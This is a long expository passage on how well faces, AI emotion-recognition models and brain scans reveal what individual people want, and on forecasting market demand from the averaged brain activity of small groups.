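Researchers also disagree about how strongly emotions and facial expressions are connected. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined studies of whether the six emotions occur with their predicted expressions. On average, the full expression appeared in a proportion of .13 of emotional episodes, or about one in eight. Including partial expressions raised the proportion to .23. The intensity of people's reported emotion correlated with the intensity of their expression at .30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

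Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They pointed out that the association was 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. They also thought it would have been even larger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had not left some studies out of the main analyses, such as those that compared people with themselves and those that measured "amusement".

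Both sides can be right, because an effect can be large for psychology and still be a poor basis for judging one person. A correlation of .30 means that the intensity of people's expressions accounts for about 9% (.30 squared) of the variation in the intensity of their reported emotions. Suppose a program has to decide whether a viewer is more amused than the typical viewer, knowing only whether the viewer is smiling more than is typical. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a correlation of .30 would make the program right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

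The same weak signal can be useful for a group. If 101 viewers were all more amused than usual, and the program had an independent 60% chance of being right about each of them, there would be about a 98% chance that most of its verdicts were right. So a company comparing two advertisements might learn something from viewers' faces even though the program is often wrong about individual viewers. But as with the coffee drinker's heart rates, more readings help little if the same thing disturbs them all, such as a dark room or a wish to smile politely at the researcher.

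The .13 figure measures only reliability. A full expression could be rare and still be strong evidence when it appears, like the gasp in the earlier holiday example. To test this, researchers would need the specificity figures that most studies leave out.

### Muscle recordings and smiles for an audience

Recording facial muscle activity measures valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant something feels, more finely than watching for a smile. In laboratory experiments, the frowning muscle typically becomes more active when people see unpleasant pictures and less active than at rest when they see pleasant ones, so its activity can reveal small changes in valence in both directions. The smiling muscle responds mainly to pleasant things, although a grimace can activate it too.

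Barrett and colleagues describe this method as the most sensitive and objective way to measure facial movement, but impractical. They found 123 articles that used it, and none measured natural facial movements in everyday life, so for now it is mostly a way to compare reactions in a laboratory.

Better measurement also does not show whom a smile is for. Psychologists have often treated the Duchenne smile, which raises both the cheeks and the corners of the lips, as a sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. Only 8 of 55 winners showed a Duchenne smile in one study, and 25 of 119 in the other. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' self-reported happiness did.

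Children learn early to smile for others. In an experiment by the psychologist Pamela Cole, preschool children expected a reward and received a disappointing present, such as a pair of cheap, broken sunglasses. They smiled and thanked the adult who gave it to them, but their slumped shoulders and negative remarks about the present suggested they were not pleased.

*A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* offers the evolutionary explanation that whether an emotion comes with an expression depends on the advantages and disadvantages of showing it to others. An observer can therefore infer a feeling that isn't there, as when a customer smiles at a salesperson out of politeness, or miss a real one, as when the same customer looks blankly at a phone while feeling delighted.

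### AI models and people's own reports

Modern AI models use faces and voices. In *When Audio and Video Mislead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three multimodal models the words of a conversation, with or without recordings of the speaker. Adding the audio improved accuracy in all six combinations of model and dataset, although only four gains were statistically significant. Replacing the correct audio and video with unrelated recordings reduced accuracy in all 18 comparisons. But one of the two datasets consists of scenes from the television comedy *Friends*, and the standard labels in both come from observers, so the scores measure how well a model matches observers' judgments.

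*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested speech and language models against speakers' own ratings of their feelings. Some models were trained only on observers' labels, some were also trained on self-reports, and others were general-purpose language models. The test used two sets of recordings. MuSE contains unscripted monologues, and the speakers rated their feelings after each one. IEMOCAP contains acted conversations, and the actors rated themselves after watching the recordings. The table shows agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Each figure for the models is the best result from any of them.

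| Recordings | What the researchers compared | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE | Models and observers | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| MuSE | Models and speakers | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| MuSE | Observers and speakers | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| IEMOCAP | Models and observers | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| IEMOCAP | Models and speakers | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP | Observers and speakers | 0.78 | 0.56 |

For the monologues, the models agreed much more with observers than with the speakers. Human observers did no better than the best models at judging the speakers' valence, and neither could judge their arousal. Results were better for the acted conversations, perhaps because actors who watch themselves on video are in much the same position as an observer.

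Valence was easier to judge when the subject mattered to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate the personal significance of each monologue from 1 to 5. The same model's agreement with speakers about valence was 0.8 at the highest level, 0.49 at the next, and close to zero at the two lowest. This is encouraging for conversations about a divorce or an illness, but less so for reactions to advertisements, most of which are probably nearer the bottom of the scale.

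Tests of posts that combine text and pictures gave similar results. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, then had readers and AI models guess the labels. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of correct cases found with the share of guesses that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Readers agreed with each other more (.57) than with the person who posted (.47). The multimodal model Qwen3-VL scored .49 with text and pictures, .47 with text alone and .30 with pictures alone, so most of the useful information was in the words.

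A model can learn quite a lot about valence from words alone when someone chooses to explain how they feel. In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) had 19 adults describe everyday events to a support system over 14 days. The system used Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate their feelings from text, without access to their faces or tone of voice. Over 1,093 sessions, its estimates of valence correlated .68 with the participants' own ratings and were off by an average of 1.2 points on a nine-point scale. The correlation for arousal was only .24. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, which use a stricter measure of agreement, and the system also had background information about each person.

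Some of the disagreement between models and speakers may also come from speakers mislabeling their own feelings. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) acknowledges that nobody else can check whether people's labels match what they felt.

### From an emotion to a want

Suppose a program correctly detects that someone looking at a holiday offer on their phone is angry. If the booking page has frozen just before payment, the anger is a sign that they want the holiday, and the company should fix the page and keep the offer open. If the price has just doubled, they may no longer want the holiday at that price. They might also be angry about being shown advertisements at all, in which case the company should stop sending them. The right response depends on what caused the anger.

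Appraisal theories hold that emotions come from how people evaluate events, including whether an event is pleasant and whether it helps or blocks a goal. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which particular evaluations directly produce particular facial movements. If this is correct, a face might reveal that something is blocking a person's goal, but not what the goal is.

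People find these evaluations hard to guess even with more information than a face provides. Bagdon and colleagues asked readers to guess how each post's writer had evaluated the event behind it, on 21 dimensions such as pleasantness and support for the writer's goals. Readers did about as well as someone who always guessed the average answer. Readers and models did better when they correctly identified the event that had caused the post.

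A system trained to detect desire directly might learn from wrong labels. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants in simulated customer-service chats labelled their own emotions, and outside annotators labelled the same messages. Of the messages that participants labelled neutral, annotators labelled as desire, or both, an average of 15.0% had both labels. A model trained on the annotators' labels would learn to assign the desire label to some customers who reported no particular feeling.

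Errors in the two inferences also compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of the customers a program identifies as angry really are angry, and that half of those are angry at the offer. If the company withdrew the offer from everyone the program identified, it would respond to the right problem in only 35% of cases. Detecting anger perfectly would raise this to 50%. To do better, the company would have to find out what the customers were angry about, by checking whether the page had frozen or by asking them.

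## Can a brain scan show what one person will choose?

Working out what a person wants from their face takes two inferences, but a brain scan might require only one. If part of the brain becomes more active the more a person wants something, researchers could compare that activity for a beach holiday and a city break to predict which one the person will book. Most of this research uses fMRI, and "wants" nearly always means "would choose" in these studies.

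### How researchers find a value signal

A participant lies in a scanner while a screen shows snacks, mugs or films one at a time. The participant also rates each item, states a price they would pay for it, or chooses between items. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, or voxels, often about three millimetres wide, and records blood oxygen in each of them every few seconds. For each voxel, researchers then estimate an equation:

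activity = β × worth + error

Here "worth" is the rating or price, and β is how much activity rises per unit of worth. If β is reliably above zero, the voxel contains a value signal, which is brain activity that rises with how much an option is worth to the person at the time, as measured by choices or ratings.

Value signals appear most consistently in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, and in the ventral striatum, which lies deep in the brain. The ventral striatum includes the nucleus accumbens, a small structure that responds to expected rewards. In *Neural Random Utility*, Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019) cite meta-analyses of more than 200 datasets that link the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex to value, regardless of how economists estimate it. The link holds for food, lotteries, charitable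 donations and political preferences.

To predict a choice, researchers reverse the equation, using brain activity as the predictor and the probability of choosing as the outcome. This makes noise in the scan data more damaging. Webb and colleagues explain that noise in the outcome makes the estimated coefficient, β, less certain but does not bias it, whereas noise in the predictor pulls the estimate towards zero, so a real connection between activity and choice looks weaker than it is.

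### Testing a decoder on new choices

Decoding choices is also statistically difficult because a brain scan has far more voxels than any experiment has choices. *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013) had about 45,000 usable voxels per person and 50 choices. With so many voxels, some will match a person's choices by luck. Any 48 unrelated voxels could fit 48 choices perfectly and still be useless for predicting the next one.

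To guard against this, Smith and colleagues fitted their decoder to 48 choices and used it to predict the remaining two. They did this 25 times, leaving out a different two each time. They also used the LASSO, a method that penalises the decoder for the weight it gives each voxel, so that most voxels get no weight and only the most informative remain.

Even when a decoder is tested on held-back choices, its accuracy can be misleading if the same items appear in the training and test sets. The first ten participants in this experiment chose between randomly drawn pairs of snacks, so a snack in a test pair had usually appeared in the training pairs too. The decoder was right well over 80% of the time, which the researchers thought implausibly high. They realised that it could be recognising the snacks. Suppose someone picks crisps over nuts and nuts over raisins in the training choices. By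 chance, some voxel will be active only for crisps and another only for raisins. By giving the first voxel a high weight and the second a low one, the decoder can correctly predict that the person will choose crisps over raisins without detecting how much they like either. For the remaining participants, each snack appeared in only one pair.

### Shopping, cars and passive viewing

The best-known early experiment, *Neural Predictors of Purchases* (Knutson, Rick and colleagues, 2007), measured brain activity in 26 people as they decided whether to buy each of 80 products. They saw each product for four seconds, then its price for four seconds, and then had four seconds to choose. Activity in the nucleus accumbens rose with how much people liked the product. Once the price appeared, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex was higher when the price was low compared with what the person would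 pay, and activity in the right insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, was higher before people declined to buy.

*Neural mechanisms of credit card spending*, which reused the task, adds that these signals predict purchases at different moments. It describes activity in the striatum as the leading predictor of a purchase, significant when the product and price appear but not by the time of the decision. Activity in the vmPFC predicts purchases from the time the price appears. The striatum therefore seems closer to attraction, and the vmPFC closer to a judgement about the whole deal.

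Knutson and colleagues used the three brain readings to predict purchases with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for chance. That baseline presumably treats buying and not buying as equally common, but people bought only about 30% of the products, so always predicting "no" would have been right about 70% of the time. The experiment shows which signals precede a purchase, but the readings came only four seconds before participants pressed a button, when they already knew they were about to decide.

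Tusche, Bode and Haynes (2010) removed the shopping task in *Neural responses to unattended products predict later consumer choices*. Participants saw pictures of cars without knowing they would later be asked which ones they would be willing to buy. One group paid close attention to the cars and rated how attractive they were. The other group did a distracting task while the cars appeared outside their focus of attention. A decoder predicted the later answers from brain activity about equally well in both groups.

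Dias (2010), in *Attended and unattended products direct buying options using the same neural circuits*, reports that the attentive group had 17 men and the distracted group had 15, all interested in cars. Using activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, accuracy was 73% for the attentive group and 76% for the distracted group. Using the insula, it was 72% and 73%.

These figures are high for the field, and they suggest that the brain evaluates things a person is hardly looking at. But the choices were hypothetical, and nobody had to weigh a car against its price. Smith and colleagues also point out that the decoder did not have to predict choices about new items. It might therefore have gained some of its accuracy by recognising particular items, as the earlier decoder did with crisps.

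Levy and colleagues (2011) used a simpler rule that did not need training on anyone's choices. In their experiment, which Webb and colleagues later reanalysed, 12 people lay in a scanner and looked at 20 items, including DVDs, CDs, stationery and lottery tickets. The researchers ranked the items by how strongly each person's medial prefrontal cortex responded to them. Outside the scanner, participants then chose twice between the items in each possible pair. The rule predicted that they would pick the item that had produced the stronger response.

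Predictions from brain activity were right 56% of the time overall and 83% of the time for items at opposite ends of the ranking, so the size of the difference in activity contained useful information. The participants' inconsistency cannot explain the low overall figure. They changed their choice in only 9.3% of pairs when they saw them again, so a predictor that always gave the same answer for a pair could have been right about 95% of the time.

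The viewing was also not entirely passive. Smith and colleagues note that every few trials, Levy's participants had to decide whether to buy one of the items. This may have led them to look at every item as something they might buy.

The reanalysis suggests that measurement error is the main difficulty. Five of the items were lottery tickets with a 50% chance of winning a prize of between $10 and $30. People preferred the bigger prizes. But a standard model predicted that demand would rise by only about 2% for the larger lotteries using readings from the medial prefrontal cortex, or 5% using readings from the striatum. When Webb and colleagues corrected for measurement error, these figures rose to about 10% and 20%. Even after the correction, the scans poorly predicted whether someone would prefer a chance of $30 to a chance of $10.

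Decoding is also difficult when the options are very similar, as they often are in shops. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) had 20 women choose between two packages for the same biscuit or dairy product, one designed to look healthier. The best accuracy from any brain region was 61.2%. Because the researchers searched the whole brain for the best region, chance probably inflated that figure, and the region's accuracy would tend to fall in a new experiment.

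### Fifty surprise choices

Smith and colleagues, in a paper published in 2014, ran the most careful test of whether a scan can predict one person's choices. Participants fasted for four hours and then saw pictures of 100 snacks in the scanner, each three times. They knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one snack at the end, which gave them a reason to care, but they didn't know they would be asked to choose. After the scan, they chose one snack from each of 50 pairs, with a real chance of having to eat one of their choices.

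For the 17 people who saw each snack in only one pair, the decoder was right 61.3% of the time on average, with individual results ranging from 44% to 76%. It did significantly better than guessing for nine of them, and was right 68.2% of the time for that group. For the other eight, it was right 53.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

The 68.2% figure may be inflated by luck, because the researchers selected those nine people by how well the decoder had done on them. If the decoder's true success rate were 61.3% for everyone, luck alone would still put roughly seven to nine of the 17 people above the threshold for statistical significance, since each made only 50 choices. The decoder would appear to be right about 67% or 68% of the time for those people. The success rates alone therefore don't establish that the method works for some people and fails for others.

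Better evidence for such a split comes from the probability the decoder gave with its prediction for each pair. Smith and colleagues judged these probabilities by their calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match what happens. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is how far the probabilities are from 50%. A forecaster who says "50%" for every pair of snacks has perfect calibration but no resolution, so the forecasts don't help predict which snack a person will choose. Resolution would be high if the forecaster said "99%" every time, but calibration would be poor if only 60% of those predictions were right.

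For the nine successful participants, the decoder's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well. It was right 56.7% of the time where its average confidence was 53.8%, and 84.4% of the time where its average confidence was 92.7%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each 10-point rise in confidence. For the other eight, confidence and accuracy had no detectable relationship. Luck in selecting the nine would not easily produce such a large difference, so the decoder probably works better for some people than for others. Smith and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have paid attention to the pictures, and that noise from the scanner or from small movements may also have contributed.

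The decoder's average confidence was almost the same for the people whose choices it could predict (72.9%) as for the rest (72.6%). A company using such a decoder could not tell from the output whether it worked for a particular customer. The company would have to check the predictions against many of that customer's real choices, which would already tell it a lot about the customer's tastes without a scan.

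### Does a scan add anything to asking?

Smith and colleagues did not test whether scans improve on asking people. They collected ratings of how much each participant liked every snack, but left comparing brain data with such reports for later work. Their experiment therefore shows that scans contain information about choices, but not that a scan is needed to get it.

Two of the other groups did make comparisons. Knutson and colleagues used participants' ratings of each product and the difference between its price and what they said they would pay. Webb and colleagues used each item's price and average Amazon star rating. The table shows how well each kind of information accounted for people's choices. A pseudo-R² measures how much better a model fits the choices than one without useful predictors, from 0 (no better) to 1 (a perfect fit). Each cell in the last column gives two percentages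 because the result depends on how it is calculated.

| Information in the model | Knutson and colleagues: pseudo-R² | Webb and colleagues: choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity only | 0.105 | 57.9% or 60.3% |
| Ratings and prices only | 0.528 | 64.5% or 65.4% |
| Both | 0.533 | 69.6% or 71.0% |

In the shopping experiment, people's answers predicted their choices far better than their brain activity did, and adding the scans to the answers improved the fit by only 0.005. That improvement was statistically significant, but the analysis pooled 3,909 decisions, enough for even a tiny improvement to be significant. The apparent influence of the brain signals also fell by about half once the model included people's answers, so much of what the scanner detected was something participants could have said.

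The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the scans, because people gave their ratings after they had decided what to buy. Choosing can change how much a person likes the options, which is why Van der Laan and colleagues left the second round of choices out of their predictions. A person who has just bought a lamp may rate it more highly to justify the purchase, so the rating would partly reflect the choice it is supposed to predict. Collecting the ratings before the choices would make the test fairer.

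The gain from scans looks larger in the reanalysis of Levy's data, at about five percentage points. But there, brain activity improved on predictions from a product's price and star rating, which reflects strangers' opinions. It may not improve on predictions from the person's own answer. These percentages also come from testing models on the same choices used to fit them, although Webb and colleagues report that their results held when they set aside half the choices for testing.

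There is little evidence that a brain scan predicts a person's choices better than asking them does, at least for ordinary products and people who have no reason to hide their tastes. Researchers have also tried using neural readings for a different purpose, to discourage people from lying about what something is worth to them. Averaging brain activity over a group can help forecast what a much larger population will do, even where it does little to predict any one person's choice.

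### Memories and experiences

Snacks and lottery tickets are simpler than a holiday, whose value lies in what the person will do and remember. *Hippocampal blood oxygenation predicts choices about everyday consumer experiences* (Basavaraj, Reimann and colleagues, 2025) compared risky choices about experiences with risky choices about money. The researchers used deep learning, in which a network of many layers learns which patterns in the data are useful. The ventral striatum and insula are important for predicting choices about money, but the researchers found that the hippocampus, best known for its part in memory, was key to predicting choices about experiences.

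They suggest that people judge a possible experience by recalling similar ones from their own lives. This is plausible, since someone considering a week at the beach may well think about last summer. If they are right, a decoder built on snacks or money might use the wrong brain signals to predict what a person thinks of a holiday.

But hippocampal activity also increases when people take longer to decide between two ordinary snacks, and people with hippocampal damage make such choices more slowly and less consistently. The signal might therefore reflect recalling a holiday, working out a difficult choice, or both. A decoder could predict the choice equally well in any of these cases.

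### Is it really value?

Attributing hippocampal activity to memory is a reverse inference, which means inferring a mental state from activity in a brain region. Poldrack's analysis of Broca's area showed that such inferences can be weak.

In 2011 the marketing consultant Martin Lindstrom wrote in the *New York Times* that people love their iPhones, citing brain scans in which a ringing phone activated the insula. Poldrack and dozens of other neuroscientists replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies. Even if love activated the insula every time, the likelihood ratio would be about 3 (1 divided by one third), on the border between weak and moderate evidence. In the shopping experiment, activity in the right insula was associated with a decision not to buy.

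A decoder tested on real choices does not depend on reverse inference if its users claim only that it predicts choices. The results from Smith and colleagues give a reason to doubt the stronger claim that such a decoder measures how much a person values something, because theirs became less accurate when they restricted it to the vmPFC and ventral striatum. They explain that activity in these regions is hard to measure cleanly, and that attention and arousal, which involve many other parts of the brain, also tend to rise with value. Their decoder may have succeeded partly by detecting that a snack had caught someone's attention.

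EEG studies have the same difficulty. *Neural signals of selective attention*, which describes an experiment with a simulated shop, reviews evidence that brain responses associated with attention also vary with people's preferences for consumer goods, and suggests that attention signals can therefore indicate preferences. They can, but people also pay attention to things that are shocking, unfamiliar or very expensive, even when they don't want them.

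Grabenhorst and Rolls describe how the brain's response to a taste or smell also depends on the person's task. Different regions become more involved depending on whether the person is attending to how pleasant it is or to a physical property such as its intensity, so the same food can produce different readings.

In most experiments on choice, participants have to pick the option they like best. The option with the highest value is then also the one that best fits the goal of the task, so a signal that follows one will follow the other. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated the two by showing people sets of products and asking them sometimes to pick the best and sometimes the worst.

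Under both instructions, activity in the value regions mostly followed how well the products fitted the current goal, rather than how much people liked them. When the task was to find the worst product, a thoroughly disliked one produced a response that researchers would normally interpret as high value. People usually choose faster when all the options are good, but they were faster at picking the worst when all the options were bad. The researchers also found separate signals of expected reward, so the brain does register how good things are, but the signals that best matched people's choices mainly reflected the goal.

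Suppose someone is deciding which subscription to cancel. A strong "value signal" for a streaming service might mean that they have found the one they want to cancel. To interpret the signal, an observer would have to know what the person was trying to do.

The signals can still be useful when nobody has set a goal. Smith's participants did not know they would be choosing, yet the decoder predicted many of their choices. But they did know they would have to eat something, and may have been asking themselves what they would enjoy. Dieters are a harder case, because they may find a food tempting and also have a goal that counts against eating it.

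The scale of a value signal can also shift. In a doctoral dissertation at the California Institute of Technology, Cross compared how people's brains represent the value of single items and of bundles, and found that the signal adjusted rapidly to the range of values on offer instead of following one absolute scale. A strong response to a holiday might then mean only that it was the best thing the person had seen in the past few minutes. Levy's data suggest that the scale can be stable enough within one session to compare items, since differences in activity measured over an hour still predicted choices. But comparing readings from different days or different people would require evidence that the scale was the same.

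### Seventy analyses and repeated scans

Even the basic finding that a region responds to value can depend on who analyses the scans. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 research teams the same fMRI data, from 108 people who had accepted or rejected gambles with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. Each team gave a yes or no answer to the same nine hypotheses about whether activity in the vmPFC, the ventral striatum and the amygdala changed with the size of the possible gains or losses. No two teams analysed the data in exactly the same way.

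The teams mostly agreed on four of the nine hypotheses. About 84% found that activity in the vmPFC fell as possible losses grew in one version of the task, and only about 6% supported each of the three hypotheses about the amygdala. Between 21% and 37% supported each of the other five. These included the hypotheses that activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum rises with the possible gain, which is close to the textbook description of a value signal.

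The teams disagreed partly because they used different methods to decide whether an effect was strong enough to count. Many of them produced similar maps of brain activity, and combining the maps revealed considerable agreement. The disagreement means that one team's claim to have found a value signal in one dataset is weaker evidence than it looks, but it does not overturn the meta-analyses, which draw on many datasets.

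Wrong predictions are easy to count, which makes a decoder's accuracy harder to exaggerate. But researchers will still exaggerate it if they try many methods and report only the most accurate. One safeguard is to show how much the result depends on the choice of method. Smith and colleagues did this by varying the share of voxels they kept. Accuracy was 61.3% with the most promising 1% and 59.3% with all of them, but it fell sharply when they kept fewer than 1%.

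The same person may also produce a different reading on another day. Elliott and colleagues (2020) combined 90 experiments that had scanned a total of 1,008 people more than once during the same task. They measured agreement between scans with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when differences between people stay the same from one scan to the next and close to 0 when those differences are mostly noise. The average was 0.397, and researchers commonly describe anything below 0.4 as poor. In two further datasets covering 11 common tasks, the values ranged from 0.067 to 0.485.

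Elliott's result makes it risky to use a scan to rank people, for example by how strongly their brains respond to rewards, or to say that someone wants a thing more than other people do because their reading is higher. The result is less damaging to the experiments on choice, which compare one person's response to crisps with the same person's response to nuts. A scanner could be poor at telling which of two people is more excitable and still show which snack each of them prefers.

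Measurement has improved since then, or at least researchers know better what to measure. Elliott's figures are for the average activity in single brain regions. Kragel and colleagues replied in 2021 that patterns across many regions, trained to predict a particular outcome, can be much more reliable, and that collecting more data from each person also helps. Decoders like Smith's use such patterns. Many laboratories now prepare their scans with shared, standard software and publish their data and full statistical maps, so others can see how much a conclusion depends on the analysis.

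Choosing in a scanner remains unlike choosing in a shop. Smith's team excluded eight of their 35 participants for moving their heads too much, despite offering a $10 bonus for keeping still. In *Machine-learning/deep-learning methods in neuromarketing and consumer neuroscience*, Bilucaglia, Mainardi and colleagues (2025) still list low ecological validity among the field's persistent problems, meaning that experiments are too unlike ordinary life. They hope machine learning will help, but a better decoder would still need recordings of people making the kinds of choices it is supposed to predict.

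## Why can a few brains forecast a market?

A travel company deciding whether to advertise a beach holiday needs to know roughly how many people will book it, not whether a particular person will. Neuroforecasting tries to estimate this by averaging the brain activity of a small group, often about 30 people, and using the average to predict how a much larger population will behave.

Companies are interested in these forecasts because product launches are expensive and often fail. *Predicting Sales of New Consumer Packaged Products* (Varga, Tusche and colleagues, 2021) puts the failure rate at about 40% and gives the example of Danone, which spent over €10 million introducing a yogurt that it later withdrew.

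### Songs and crowdfunding

In the best-known early study, Berns and Moore (2012) scanned 27 adolescents while they listened to short clips of 120 unfamiliar songs, and later found sales figures for 87 of them. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, predicted sales over the next three years. The listeners' ratings of how much they liked the songs did not correlate significantly with sales.

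Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson made a fuller comparison in *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017). They scanned 30 people who were deciding whether to fund 36 documentary films on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. The researchers picked one decision at random, and participants who had said yes paid real money. Participants also rated each project after the scan. Weeks later, 18 of the 36 projects had reached their funding targets. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 32 people and 36 projects, 14 of which succeeded.

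The table shows how often different models were right. For individual choices, the researchers balanced the data so that guessing would score 50%.

| Information in the model | One person's choices | Success on the internet | Success on the internet (repeat experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings (and, for internet success, the group's choices) | 86.4% | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Activity in selected brain regions | 57.8% | 59.1% | 61.1% |
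| Activity across the whole brain | 58.7% | 67% | not reported |

People's ratings predicted their own choices very well but barely predicted the market. Brain activity predicted both poorly, but it predicted the market better than the ratings did.

The advantage was small, however, and simpler information could have matched it. In the first experiment, 10 of the 12 projects illustrated with a face succeeded, compared with 6 of the 12 with text and 2 of the 12 with a place. Someone who predicted success for the faces and failure for everything else would have been right about 26 of the 36 projects, or 72%. That rule was chosen with hindsight, and activity in the nucleus accumbens still helped to forecast success after the researchers allowed for the type of picture. But in the repeat experiment, someone who predicted failure every time would have been right about 22 of the 36 projects, also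 61.1%.

The better evidence is that the nucleus accumbens stood out both times. Activity there and in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted what individuals chose, but only activity in the nucleus accumbens helped forecast what happened on the internet.

### A shared first reaction

Knutson and his collaborators explain this by dividing a choice into stages. A person who sees the holiday offer first has a quick emotional reaction, which involves the nucleus accumbens if it is pleasant excitement. The medial prefrontal cortex then combines that reaction with other considerations, such as memories of last summer, the person's savings and the school term dates. The result motivates the person to book or to scroll past.

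The theory is that people's first reactions are similar, while their later considerations differ. In an article from the Rotterdam School of Management (2025), Genevsky compares the first reaction to the smell of fresh bread, which most people respond to in much the same way even if they go on to buy different things.

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, write the idea as an equation:

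worth of an option to a person = shared part + personal part

An individual's choice depends on both the shared part and the personal part. In a large population, the personal parts mostly cancel out, because one person's bad memory of a beach offsets another's good one. The shared part remains, so a signal that follows only that part can forecast a market better than the choices of a few people.

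If this is right, the brain activity that best forecasts a market is the least informative about what sets any one person apart. A travel company could learn from it that beaches appeal to people in general, but not that a particular customer burns easily and would prefer Norway.

Some EEG researchers look for shared reactions more directly. *A Sound Prediction* used neural synchrony (how similarly different listeners' brains respond to the same song) to predict how often people would stream it. Because synchrony compares people, it can't be calculated for a single listener.

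### The arithmetic of averaging

A signal can forecast a market well and still say little about any one person. Suppose each person's reading for a product is the sum of a shared component and a personal one, and that the personal component varies nine times as much (that is, its variance is nine times as large). Suppose also that the personal components are independent of each other. The correlation between the shared component and the average reading of *n* people is then

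1 / √(1 + 9/*n*)

| People averaged | Correlation with the shared component |
|---|---|
| 1 | .32 |
| 10 | .73 |
| 30 | .88 |
| 100 | .96 |

The shared component accounts for a tenth of the variation in one person's readings, but 77% of the variation in the average of 30 people's readings. The average still predicts any one individual's readings poorly. Its correlation with the reading of someone outside the group is only .28, and an infinitely large group would raise this only to .32.

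In this example, the "personal" component includes both real differences in taste and measurement errors, such as those caused by a participant moving their head. Averaging removes both. So a successful forecast doesn't confirm the theory's claim that the discarded part was personal deliberation, since much of it could have been noise from the scanner.

Averaging also works on ratings and choices, so it can't alone explain why brain activity would forecast better than they do. One possible reason is that the shared component makes up a smaller part of people's choices than of their early brain activity. Another is that the people scanned have tastes in common that the wider population lacks. Thirty students may all like cheap hostels, and averaging their answers would preserve that preference.

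### Does it matter who is in the scanner?

The 2025 paper tested whether brain activity forecasts well even when the people in the scanner are unlike the market. It reused scans of 32 people from the crowdfunding research and of 33 people who had watched 32 YouTube videos. The researchers then asked 2,956 internet users to choose between the crowdfunding projects and asked another 992 whether they would keep watching the videos. They divided each internet sample into quarters by how closely its members matched the scanned group in age, sex, education and other characteristics.

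The table gives R², the share of the variation in the projects' or videos' popularity that each model accounted for.

| Internet users | Crowdfunding: group's choices | Crowdfunding: group's brain activity | Videos: group's choices | Videos: group's brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Most similar quarter | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Least similar quarter | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

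In the crowdfunding experiment, the group's choices forecast the preferences of similar people about as well as their brain activity did. Combining the two worked best, with an R² of 0.36. As the theory predicts, choices were much less accurate for the least similar people, while brain activity remained as accurate as before. The video experiment provides weaker support because the scanned group's choices did not forecast anyone's preferences, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

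The "market" in this test was also a set of internet volunteers who stated their preferences. Those preferences correlated only weakly with outcomes on the real websites (.12 for crowdfunding and .24 for videos).

The paper also checked whether people's brains reacted alike to the same projects and videos. In the nucleus accumbens, the reliability of the whole group's average was .44 for crowdfunding and .41 for videos, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The statistics reported with these figures imply that agreement between one person and another was only about .02. On these figures, a single reading would correlate about .15 with the shared component and the group's average about .65, so the real signal was weaker than the one in the example above.

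Agreement was lower in the medial prefrontal cortex, at .27 and .20, and not statistically significant. The theory depends on a difference between the two regions, but one result can be significant and another not, even when the true difference between them is small. So the claim that first reactions are more widely shared than later deliberation is plausible and has some support, but it isn't well established.

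Which brain region forecasts a market may also depend on what people are choosing. In a 2012 study, Falk, Berkman and Lieberman scanned 30 smokers as they watched ads from three anti-smoking campaigns. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, not the nucleus accumbens, forecast which campaigns would bring the most calls to a helpline. Perhaps a decision to give up smoking depends more on reflection than a decision to watch a video does. But three campaigns can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would have been correct one time in six.

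### What the supermarket study's 18% means

Albuquerque, Tusche and colleagues (2026) ran the most commercially realistic test in *Do fMRI Data Improve Predictions of Product Adoption by Store Managers*, studying 56 foods and drinks with a German chain of nearly 7,000 supermarkets. They surveyed 1,451 customers and scanned 44 people making purchase decisions with real money. They tried to predict how many stores would stock each product and how much of it each store would sell.

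In *Can brain scans help retailers predict grocery sales?* (Dolan, 2026), surveys were better than brain scans at predicting what store managers would do. Adding the survey reduced errors in those forecasts by 11.3%, and the most useful question was whether other people would buy the product. Scans were better at predicting sales, and improved forecasts for a product's second year by 18%.

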